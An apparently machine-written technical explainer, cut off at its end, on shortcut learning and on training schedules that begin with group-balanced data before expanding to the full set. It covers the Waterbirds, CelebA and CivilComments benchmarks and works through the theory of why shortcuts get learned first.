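# Training schedules that start from shortcut-balanced data and expand it gradually

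## What dataset shortcuts are and why the order of training data might matter

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label in the training data but does not predict it reliably elsewhere. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many such cases. In one, a network for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and predicted pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this, because larger datasets usually have the same biases.

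The core feature is the one that determines the label, such as the animal or the diseased lung. Papers often call the shortcut a spurious feature, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists other names for the problem. According to the survey, a shortcut can also reflect a real correlation rather than an accident of data collection. For example, waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds. The background is a shortcut only because the task is to recognize the bird.

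Some methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts change the order of the training data. They begin with a subset in which the shortcut does not predict the label, then add the rest of the data in steps.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A group is the set of all examples with the same combination of label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four, with the sizes that *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

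| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The first and last groups are shortcut-consistent, meaning that the background alone is enough to predict the label correctly. They contain 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so the shortcut share is 0.95. The other 240 images are shortcut-contradicting. At a share of 0.5, the background would predict the label no better than chance.

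The last column shows what happens to a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It scores 95% on the training data and gets every image in two of the groups wrong. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it gets 2,897 of 5,794 images right, which is 50%. Even that warning can disappear from a published average, because Sagawa and colleagues weight their test average by the group proportions of the training set, and under that weighting the background-only classifier is back at 95%. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

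$$\min_{y,\,a} \; P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{shortcut value } a).$$

For the background-only classifier it is zero.

### What ordinary training does with such data

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for network weights $W$ that make the average loss over all $N$ training examples small:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(y_i f(x_i; W)\big).$$

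Here $f$ is the network's score for example $x_i$, the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step moves the weights opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest: $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla L(W)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the training set is an epoch.

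Most training runs add momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones:

$$g \leftarrow \gamma g + (1-\gamma)\nabla L(W), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta g.$$

With the common setting $\gamma = 0.9$, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the update and older gradients supply the rest.

Training minimizes the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only 1.2% of the terms in that average, so a network can remove most of the loss by learning to recognize the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on other images, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. A network they stopped after one epoch had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to those of the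 background-only classifier.

Later runs of ordinary training did somewhat better, with worst-group accuracy of 70.0% in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and 69.1% in *Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO* (Barbalau, 2024). Some of the gain may come from early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on validation data instead of the last one. This helps on Waterbirds because the validation set, unlike the training set, splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set cut from ordinary skewed data would make such choices noisier.

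### CelebA and CivilComments

Two other datasets appear in almost every comparison of methods, and their shortcuts are less clear-cut than a lake behind a duck.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of these 162,770 images, so CelebA looks nearly balanced by this measure. Labelling everyone non-blond is right for 85%. The imbalance is within the blond class, which is 94% women. Gender is strong evidence about hair colour, since 24% of the women are blond compared with 2% of the men, but "non-blond" is still the better guess for both. Even so, the shortcut reduces accuracy on the worst group. In 2019, ordinary training gave Sagawa and colleagues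 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. Later runs of ordinary training got 45.0% (Deng and colleagues) and 62.6% (Barbalau) on the worst group.

CivilComments contains comments from an online platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive. The task is to flag toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group. About 8% of all comments are toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). In a training set of about 405,000 comments with identity labels, *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022) found toxicity rates of 11% for comments about Christians, 14% for women, 15% for men and 24% for Muslims. A model can therefore lower its loss by treating the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, although about three quarters of the comments about Muslims are not toxic.

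The usual version of the task comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection. This version pairs each of eight identities with the two labels, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, since one comment can mention both women and Muslims. In *WILDS*, ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Deng and colleagues got 58.2% on the worst group in 2023.

All three datasets are old but still in use. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) evaluates on Waterbirds and CelebA, and *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) evaluates on Civil Comments.

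### Why easy-first ordering is risky

The idea that order matters is older than the work on shortcuts. Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a meaningful order, normally from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) formally defined it in *Curriculum Learning*. Each example gets a weight between 0 and 1 that never decreases during training and ends at 1. The data distribution must also become more diverse, meaning that its entropy rises. In the simplest case, examples are added to the training set in stages until it contains the full dataset.

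In the clearest experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a small network first learned to tell squares, circles and equilateral triangles apart, then moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles of every shape. Test error was lowest when the network spent half of its 256 epochs on the easy shapes. To check whether the improvement came only from seeing more examples, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start, and it did significantly worse.

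The order of training data may affect the final network even when training ends on the same data, because a neural network's loss has many minima. With a single minimum, the order should make no difference, given enough time. With many, Bengio and colleagues suggest, the early examples steer the weights towards one region rather than another. On Waterbirds, the 300-epoch network fitted all 4,795 training images perfectly but still misclassified 40% of its worst group, so a perfect fit to the training data does not determine whether a network relies on the bird or the background.

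By the same argument, the easy-first order is dangerous when the data contain a shortcut, because the easy examples tend to be the shortcut-consistent ones. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tracked the loss separately for shortcut-consistent and shortcut-contradicting examples on datasets such as Colored MNIST, where the colour of a handwritten digit almost always gives the digit away. Loss on the shortcut-consistent examples dropped quickly to nearly zero. Loss on the shortcut-contradicting examples rose at first, as the network learned the colour and became more confidently wrong about the exceptions, and began to fall only once the other loss had almost vanished.

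Nam and colleagues found that networks relied on the shortcut only when it was easier to learn than the core feature. They tested this by swapping the roles of colour and digit. When 99% of the training images were consistent with the shortcut, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images with no link between colour and digit, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the link. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the potential shortcut, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. However, according to the 2024 survey, models sometimes prefer a shortcut that is not inherently easier to learn, for instance when the core feature is noisier.

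Sorting such data from easy to hard therefore makes the shortcut share in the first stage even higher than in the full dataset. Barbalau argues that an easy-first curriculum would encode the shortcut in the weights before anything else, and has also measured this failure. Methods for finding shortcut-contradicting examples without group labels provide indirect evidence. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model and treats the examples it gets wrong as the shortcut-contradicting ones. Another method that Barbalau describes is very nearly an easy-first curriculum, since it drops the highest-loss examples after every epoch to leave a subset where the shortcut always works.

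### Starting balanced, and the alternatives

The remedy still uses growing training sets but begins with a warm-up stage on a balanced subset, which has equally many examples from every group. In Waterbirds, that means 56 images from each group, or 224 in total, and the background does not predict the label within this subset. An expansion stage then adds the remaining images in small batches until the model trains on everything. Deng and colleagues call their version Progressive Data Expansion. The procedure fits the 2009 definition of a curriculum, which does not specify what counts as "easy", but it requires knowing the group of every training example. Another weakness is that the shortcut share returns to 0.95 once all the data are included, so the schedule is useful only if the network retains what it learned early.

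One of three simpler alternatives to gradual expansion is to train only on the balanced subset, which in Waterbirds means discarding 95% of the images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting data matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. In the 2023 comparison by Deng and colleagues, discarding data did about as well as the more elaborate GroupDRO on Waterbirds and CelebA but worse on CivilComments, where its worst-group accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 69.4% for GroupDRO.

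The second approach keeps all the data and reweights it throughout training. The simplest version gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, instead keeps adjusting the weights so that groups with high loss count for more. Neither version has much effect once a network fits every training example, because no group has any loss left to emphasize. On CelebA, GroupDRO trained to convergence had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training, but 88.3% when stopped after one epoch.

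The third approach corrects the model after ordinary training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrains only the network's final layer on a small balanced set, on the premise that the earlier layers have learned the core feature well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the model remains susceptible to shortcuts.

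## When a balanced start keeps a network from learning the shortcut

A warm-up stage on balanced data helps only if the network does not learn the shortcut during that stage. It might still learn it, because every image in a balanced subset of Waterbirds has a background, and backgrounds are easier to recognize than birds. In 2023, Deng and colleagues studied this question using a model simple enough that they could follow gradient descent step by step.

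### A dataset made of patches

In the model, each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a shortcut value $a$, which equals $y$ with probability $\alpha > 0.5$ and $-y$ otherwise. The shortcut share is therefore $\alpha$. The input $x$ consists of $P$ patches, each of them a list of $d$ numbers:

- One patch is the core feature, $b_c\, y\, v_c$.
- One patch is the shortcut, $b_s\, a\, v_s$.
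- The other $P-2$ patches are random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_p^2/d$ in each coordinate.

The vectors $v_c$ and $v_s$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. The strengths of the two features are $b_c$ and $b_s$, and in the model $b_c$ is positive and much smaller than $b_s$. In Waterbirds terms, the core patch is the bird and the shortcut patch is a piece of lake or forest. The patches can come in any order, just as a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph, whereas earlier analyses used linear models with every feature in a fixed position. Deng and colleagues set $P = 3$, which leaves one noise patch.

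The network has two layers:

$$f(x; W) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle w_j, x^{(p)}\rangle^3.$$

Here $x^{(p)}$ is the $p$-th patch, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Each of the $J$ filters $w_j$ is a list of $d$ weights. The network is convolutional because it applies the same filters to every patch. Its activation function, the nonlinear step between the layers, cubes its input. The network classifies an input as $+1$ when $f$ is positive. Its weights start as random numbers with mean zero and a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

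Two numbers per filter describe what the network has learned: $c_j = \langle w_j, v_c\rangle$ for the core feature and $s_j = \langle w_j, v_s\rangle$ for the shortcut. Since $y^3 = y$ and $a^3 = a$, multiplying the output by the label gives

$$y f(x) = C + y a\, S + \text{noise}, \qquad C = b_c^3 \sum_j c_j^3, \qquad S = b_s^3 \sum_j s_j^3.$$

The answer is right when this number is positive. A positive $C$ helps on every example. A positive $S$ helps on shortcut-consistent examples, where $ya = 1$, and hurts on shortcut-contradicting ones, where $ya = -1$.

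### Why the shortcut gradient cancels

For the loss $\ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, the pull that example $i$ exerts on the weights is proportional to

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

This number is close to 0 for a confident right answer, ½ when the network is undecided, and close to 1 for a confident wrong answer. A small increase in $s_j$ changes $y f(x)$ at the rate $3\,ya\,b_s^3 s_j^2$. Averaging over the $N$ training examples gives the shortcut gradient:

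$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{3 b_s^3 s_j^2}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{consistent}} r_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{contradicting}} r_i\Big).$$

The core gradient has the same form, but all its terms have the same sign:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j} = -\frac{3 b_c^3 c_j^2}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} r_i.$$

With small initial weights, the network's predictions are close to 50/50 on every example, so every $r_i$ is about ½. The bracket in the shortcut gradient is then about $\tfrac{N}{2}(2\hat\alpha - 1)$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the share measured in the training set. This is zero at a share of 0.5, while the core gradient does not depend on the share. Balanced data therefore stop the shortcut from growing without affecting the growth of the core feature, however much stronger the shortcut is.

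Deng and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that, on a balanced training set, the gradient along $v_s$ is zero from the beginning of training. Their proof doesn't establish that it is exactly zero, because it treats every $r_i$ as a number of constant size, which does not make two sums of them equal. The formula above also omits the small overlap between the noise patches and $v_s$. The cancellation is therefore generally approximate, and it is exact only while the network responds to both kinds of example in the same way.

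The approximation does little harm, because balanced data also push $S$ back toward zero. Suppose the network relies on the shortcut, with $S = 1$ and $C = 0$. Ignoring noise, $r_i$ is 0.27 for each consistent example and 0.73 for each contradicting one. At a share of 0.5, the contradicting examples outweigh the consistent ones, and the next step reduces $S$. If $S$ is negative, meaning the network associates waterbirds with land, the next step raises it for the same reason.

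At a share of 0.98 the consistent examples still win by sheer number, since $0.98 \times 0.27$ is far more than $0.02 \times 0.73$. They keep winning until

$$S = \log\frac{\hat\alpha}{1-\hat\alpha},$$

again with $C = 0$. This resting point is 3.9 for a share of 0.98, 2.9 for the 0.95 of Waterbirds, and 0 for balanced data.

The correction acts only on $S$, the sum of the filters' responses to the shortcut. Once $S$ reaches zero, the gradient vanishes, although individual filters may still have a nonzero $s_j$. A balanced warm-up thus leaves traces of the shortcut in the weights, about as large as they were at random initialization, and these can grow once training includes unbalanced data.

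### How the shortcut takes over in unbalanced data

Theorem 2.2 of Deng and colleagues describes ordinary training with a share above 0.5. It covers the first $T_0 = \tilde\Theta\big(1/(\eta\, b_s^3 \sigma_0)\big)$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, where $\tilde\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors and logarithms of $d$". For every filter $j$ and every step $t$ before $T_0$,

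$$\tilde\Theta(\eta)\, b_s^3 (2\hat\alpha - 1)\, \big(s_j^{(t)}\big)^2 \;\le\; s_j^{(t+1)} - s_j^{(t)} \;\le\; \tilde\Theta(\eta)\, b_s^3\, \hat\alpha\, \big(s_j^{(t)}\big)^2,$$

$$\tilde\Theta(\eta)\, b_c^3\, \hat\alpha\, \big(c_j^{(t)}\big)^2 \;\le\; c_j^{(t+1)} - c_j^{(t)} \;\le\; \tilde\Theta(\eta)\, b_c^3\, \big(c_j^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

After $T_0$ steps, with high probability,

$$\max_j s_j \ge \tilde\Omega(1/b_s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_j c_j = \tilde O(\sigma_0),$$

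where $\tilde\Omega$ and $\tilde O$ mean "at least" and "at most" up to the same kinds of factor.

The bounds follow from the two gradients. The lower bound on shortcut growth assumes that the contradicting examples slow it as much as possible, and the upper bound ignores them. For the core feature, the lower bound counts only the consistent examples and the upper bound counts all of them. By step $T_0$, the best shortcut filter is large enough to determine the network's output, while the best core filter is still close to its random initialization. The network therefore predicts $a$. Its accuracy is $\alpha$ overall and zero on the worst group, like that of the background-only classifier on Waterbirds.

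Both features follow the rule

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + A\,x(t)^2,$$

in which a larger $x$ grows faster. The square comes from the cubic activation, whose slope is nearly zero for a filter that barely responds to a feature. If the steps are small, each one lowers $1/x$ by about $A$, so $x$ stays almost flat for a long time and takes off after roughly $1/(A\,x(0))$ steps. A moderate difference in $A$ becomes a very large difference in $x$ by the time the faster feature takes off.

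For their simulations, Deng and colleagues chose $b_c = 0.2$, $b_s = 1$ and a share of 0.98. Leaving out the factor that both features have in common, the coefficient is at most $0.2^3 = 0.008$ for the core feature and at least $1^3 \times (2 \times 0.98 - 1) = 0.96$ for the shortcut. From equal starts, the shortcut takes off about 120 times sooner. The table applies the rule with both features starting at 0.1:

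| Step | Shortcut ($A = 0.96$) | Core feature ($A = 0.008$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.1000 |
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.1003 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.1006 |
| 12 | 1.446 | 0.1010 |

The network would need about 1,250 steps to start learning the core feature quickly. It rarely gets that many because the $r_i$ of the consistent examples are close to zero once the shortcut has removed most of the loss, so the network learns little more from these examples about either feature.

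The simulation used 10,000 training examples with $d = 50$ and a network of 40 filters. Ordinary training reached 97.7% accuracy overall and 0% on the worst group. Deng and colleagues then swapped the strengths, giving the core feature 1 and the shortcut 0.2, and kept the share at 0.98. Ordinary training now learned the core feature. The imbalance did no damage when the shortcut was the weaker feature, which fits what Nam and colleagues found in 2020 when they swapped the roles of colour and digit.

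### How much imbalance is too much

To find out when the shortcut comes first, Deng and colleagues compare its slowest possible growth with the fastest possible growth of the core feature. The shortcut wins if

$$b_c^3 < b_s^3\,(2\hat\alpha - 1).$$

With their values, this inequality becomes $0.008 < 2\hat\alpha - 1$, which holds for every share above 0.504. The balanced subset for Waterbirds has 224 examples, so replacing one contradicting example with a consistent one raises the share to $113/224 \approx 0.5045$, which is enough to satisfy it.

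Ending the warm-up early would not help much. At a share of 0.505, the shortcut grows almost 100 times more slowly than at 0.98, but the core feature grows even more slowly, so a warm-up long enough for the network to learn the core feature would also let it learn the shortcut.

The figure of 0.504 is only approximate, however. The theorem's bounds hold only up to constant factors, and the lemma used to compare growth rates requires one coefficient to become vanishingly small relative to the other as $d$ grows. Just above 0.504, the two coefficients are nearly equal. At 0.505 they are 0.010 and 0.008, so a core filter that happens to start 25% higher than the best shortcut filter would match it. It is safer to conclude only that a much stronger shortcut leaves very little room for imbalance. By contrast, with $b_c = 0.8$ and $b_s = 1$, the same condition is not met until the share passes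 0.756.

Random batches are also not perfectly balanced. The analysis uses the gradient over the whole training set, but the Waterbirds experiments used batches of 64. In batches of that size drawn from a balanced set of 224, the share of examples consistent with the shortcut typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. These deviations go in both directions and tend to average out, unlike a constant surplus of consistent examples.

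### What the theorem leaves undecided

A second condition, $b_c > b_s$, guarantees that the core feature comes first, whatever the share. The bounds do not settle some cases that meet neither condition. For example, with $b_c = 0.8$, $b_s = 1$ and a share of 0.7, the coefficient for the shortcut is between 0.40 and 0.70 and the one for the core feature is between 0.36 and 0.51, so either could be larger. The gradients at initialization favour the core feature, 0.51 to 0.40, but the theorem does not establish whether that lead lasts.

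Perfect balance is in this undecided region too. With $b_c = 0.2$, $b_s = 1$ and a share of 0.5, the bounds would allow the shortcut any coefficient from 0 to 0.5, compared with at most 0.008 for the core feature. Theorem 2.2 therefore explains why ordinary training fails, but the argument for a balanced warm-up depends on the cancellation in Lemma 3.1.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the two labels are equally common. They are not in CelebA, so a share near 0.5 does not make the shortcut harmless there. With CelebA's class sizes, the share could be exactly 0.5 while 94% of the blond people and 58% of the others were women, and gender would still be evidence about hair colour. Making all four groups the same size avoids this problem because it balances the labels as well as the shortcut. With more than two classes, the balanced share is no longer 0.5, and Deng and colleagues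 leave that case to future work.

The model also assumes small random initial weights, but the networks in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments were pretrained on other images. Pretraining can give the two features very different starting values. Since the time to take-off is $1/(A\,x(0))$, a core feature that starts 120 times larger than the shortcut would cancel the shortcut's advantage in the example above. In a pretrained network that responds mainly to backgrounds, the core feature would start even further behind. In both cases, some $r_i$ are not close to ½ at the first step, so balanced training has to rely more on correcting errors than on the initial cancellation.

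Finally, the proof assumes that the filters do not learn the noise in individual examples. This is a strong assumption for a warm-up on 224 images, because a large network can lower its loss on so few images by memorizing them. Lemma 3.1 rules out one wrong way to fit the balanced subset, but in other experiments networks have failed to learn the rule from balanced data.

### A harder rule instead of a weaker signal

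LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a case in which the core feature is more complicated than the shortcut but no weaker. Every input consists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same. Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples, which is the shortcut share. The remaining numbers are random.

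The network has two layers and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both layers learn at the same time, from a fresh batch of data at every step.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a network learns the shortcut when contradicting examples are extremely rare, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. Their Theorem 3.2 also requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. With probability at least $1 - d^{-K}$ for a large constant $K$, after on the order of $\log(d)/\eta$ steps (slightly fewer for one range of initial weights), accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-K}$ on consistent examples and at most $d^{-K}$ on contradicting ones. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that about $d$ examples, times a power of $\log d$, are enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, but that amount of data is not enough when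 the shortcut is present.

The early growth of the shortcut in this model is proportional to

$$\tfrac12 - \lambda + \text{a small term}.$$

Since $\tfrac12 - \lambda$ is half of $2\alpha - 1$, this is the factor that Deng and colleagues found for a different network and a different kind of data. The result therefore supports the cancellation argument. It also shows that the shortcut can be learned first without $b_s > b_c$. The three relevant inputs all have the same size, and the network still learns the shortcut first because it can read the shortcut from a single input.

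The growth also follows a different law. Both features grow exponentially at first, at similar rates, but the shortcut gets ahead because random initial weights give it a push about $\sqrt d$ times larger. Later, the shortcut slows the core feature's growth. As the network becomes confident and correct on the consistent examples, their gradients shrink exponentially, which removes most of the signal from which it could have learned XOR.

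The theorem does not cover a share of exactly 0.5, and LaBonte and Muthukumar predict only that discarding consistent examples slows the early learning of the shortcut. But at 0.5 the third number is just another random input, so Glasgow's proof applies. Given enough data, the network then learns the XOR rule, which is more than Lemma 3.1 guarantees. A balanced subset therefore has to contain enough examples to teach the core feature, and it may be too small if the rule is complicated.

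When contradicting examples are a fixed fraction of the data, however large $d$ is, the shortcut's early lead need not be permanent. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut component of the weights grew, overshot and shrank again, and several neurons picked up XOR around step 500. An idealized calculation for a single neuron gives the growth rate of the core feature once the shortcut has settled:

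$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is 0.28 at a share of 0.95 and 0.014 at 0.999, so the core feature emerges about 20 times more slowly at the higher share. The logarithm is the resting point of $S$ derived above, which is the same in both models. The formula is unreliable for nearly balanced data. It falls to zero at a share of 0.5 because the calculation ties the neuron's output weight to the size of its shortcut component.

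Learning the core feature late did not remove the shortcut. In the simulations, some neurons responded to XOR while others continued to respond to the shortcut. A balanced start is meant to prevent these shortcut neurons from forming. This analysis keeps the share constant, so it does not test whether they would form once the share rises.

### Unequal strengths and several shortcuts

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, start from very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, a training step on one example changes the output on another in proportion to a fixed measure of their similarity, called the neural tangent kernel. Fazla and Hashemi assume that separate parts of the network process the two features and that the similarity of examples $i$ and $k$ is

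$$K(x_k, x_i) = b_c\, y_k y_i + b_s\, a_k a_i.$$

At the start, each example pulls the output towards its own label with an average weight of ½. Adding up these pulls gives an initial learning speed of $b_c/2$ for the core feature and $b_s(2\alpha-1)/2$ for the shortcut. The shortcut is faster if and only if

$$b_s(2\alpha - 1) > b_c.$$

This condition covers every case, unlike the two from Deng and colleagues, but it holds only for the first moments of training. Whenever it is met, the expected loss at first rises on examples that contradict the shortcut and falls on those consistent with it, as in the curves that Nam and colleagues recorded on real networks. Fazla and Hashemi gave a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds the bird and the background from its training images as separate inputs. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much sooner than its response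 to the bird.

The table shows the share above which each condition predicts that the shortcut comes first:

| Core strength as a fraction of shortcut strength | Deng and colleagues | Fazla and Hashemi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.504 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.750 |
| 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.929 | 0.975 |

The strengths in the two columns are different quantities, because one model applies them to the inputs and the other to the similarities. This difference matters for a test on artificial data in which Fazla and Hashemi gave a linear model the inputs $b_c y$ and $b_s a$ and reported that its behaviour changed where their condition predicts. The similarity between two such inputs contains the squares of the strengths, so by their formula the loss on contradicting examples should begin to rise where $b_s^2(2\alpha-1) > b_c^2$. The experiment is therefore better evidence for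 the trade-off between strength and share than for an exact boundary. In both theories the shortcut's initial speed is zero at a share of 0.5, but the theories differ in how much imbalance the core feature can tolerate.

Fazla and Hashemi then let the strengths vary from example to example. The share drops out of the formula, and the initial speed of the shortcut depends on

$$\sum_{\text{consistent}} b_{s,i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{contradicting}} b_{s,i}.$$

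The total strength of the shortcut has to be equal in the examples that follow it and the examples that contradict it. Equal numbers of examples achieve this only if the average strengths are equal too. If a subset has 112 examples of each kind, but the contradicting ones have less distinct backgrounds, with an average strength of 0.8 instead of 1, the totals differ by 22.4. That is the same difference as when all 224 examples have strength 1 and 55% of them follow the shortcut. A subset with equal groups can therefore still favour the shortcut, for instance if the waterbirds on land mostly stand in front of blurred or ambiguous scenery.

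With several shortcuts, each shortcut $m$ has its own strength $b_{s,m}$ and share $\alpha_m$, and its initial speed is $b_{s,m}(2\alpha_m - 1)/2$. Balancing one leaves the others unchanged, so the guarantee from balanced data covers only the shortcuts used to define the groups. For example, if the background has a share of 0.5 but a photographer's watermark of strength 1 agrees with the label in 90% of the images, the watermark's initial speed is 0.4, and the network initially learns it faster than any core feature with a strength below 0.8.

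## Building the balanced starting subset

When every training example has a group label, building the subset takes two steps: sort the examples into groups, then draw the same number at random from each. The smallest group sets that number. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) states the rule formally. If $D_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$, the subset takes a random selection $D'_g$ from it, with

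$$|D'_g| = \min_h |D_h|.$$

Because the groups are equally large, the ordinary average loss already gives them equal weight.

In 2023, Deng and colleagues applied this rule to Waterbirds and CelebA and a looser one to CivilComments:

| Dataset | Examples per group | Starting subset | Full training set | Fraction used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 224 | 4,795 | 4.7% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 5,548 | 162,770 | 3.4% |
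| CivilComments | at most 150 | 13,705 | 269,038 | 5.1% |

Deng and colleagues also need group labels for the validation data, because their algorithm returns the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

Reweighting the groups would keep all the data, but it loses most of its effect once a network fits every training example. According to *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), reweighting is better for models too small to fit every example, while discarding data still helps the small groups in larger models. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains the benefit of discarding data geometrically, using the classifier that leaves the widest gap between two classes. If the data have heavy tails, so that extreme examples are fairly common, a larger group usually contains more of them, which pushes the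 boundary towards the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size restores the symmetry between them. Discarding examples brought no benefit with uniformly distributed data, which have no tails.

The selection also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks for 70 epochs on data that included a few examples with a spurious pattern, then for another 70 epochs without those examples. On all three datasets, the networks responded to the pattern about as strongly as before.

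### Equal groups or more data

A subset of 224 images may be too small to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. The groups don't all have to be the same size, however, because the shortcut doesn't predict the label as long as each shortcut value occurs equally often with both labels. In Waterbirds, one could take 56 birds of each kind on land and 184 of each kind on water. That gives 480 images, more than twice as many, with equally many waterbirds and landbirds and a shortcut share of 0.5.

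The difference is larger in CelebA. The subset has 1,387 blond and 1,387 non-blond men, and 22,880 blond and 22,880 non-blond women, for a total of 48,534 images instead of 5,548. But blond men make up only 2.9% of it, compared with a quarter of the strictly balanced subset, so mistakes on them add little to the average loss. The 2023 experiments used equal groups on both image datasets, so they do not show which version works better.

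Strict balance fails if a group is empty, since the size of the smallest group is then zero. This happens in CivilComments, where a comment can mention any combination of eight identities and is either toxic or not. That gives $2^8 \times 2 = 512$ groups, many of them empty or nearly empty. Deng and colleagues therefore took at most 150 comments from each group. They took 13,705 in total, so at least 92 groups must have contributed ($13{,}705/150 \approx 91.4$).

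The cap balances a combination of identities only if it has at least 150 comments with each label. If a combination has 150 non-toxic comments but only 30 toxic ones, 83% of its comments in the subset are non-toxic, and the identities still predict the label. Taking equally many toxic and non-toxic comments from each combination would fix this. But combinations that occur with only one label would drop out of the starting subset, and the network would first train on them during expansion, when they are unbalanced.

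Earlier methods avoided empty groups by merging them. Some divided the comments into four groups, according to the label and whether the comment mentioned any identity. A subset balanced this way can still have a higher rate of toxicity in comments about Muslims than in comments about Christians. Merging groups is useful in GroupDRO because it computes a loss for each group in every batch. Building a balanced starting subset doesn't require these per-group losses, since the groups are used only to choose the data.

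### Scoring examples without group labels

Most datasets have no labels for the shortcut, so the usual substitute is a second model that relies on the shortcut as much as possible. A network that has learned only backgrounds will give a waterbird on land a low probability of being a waterbird, perhaps 0.05. The bias score is one minus the probability of the correct label, or 0.95 in this case. A high score means that the shortcut probably gives the wrong answer.

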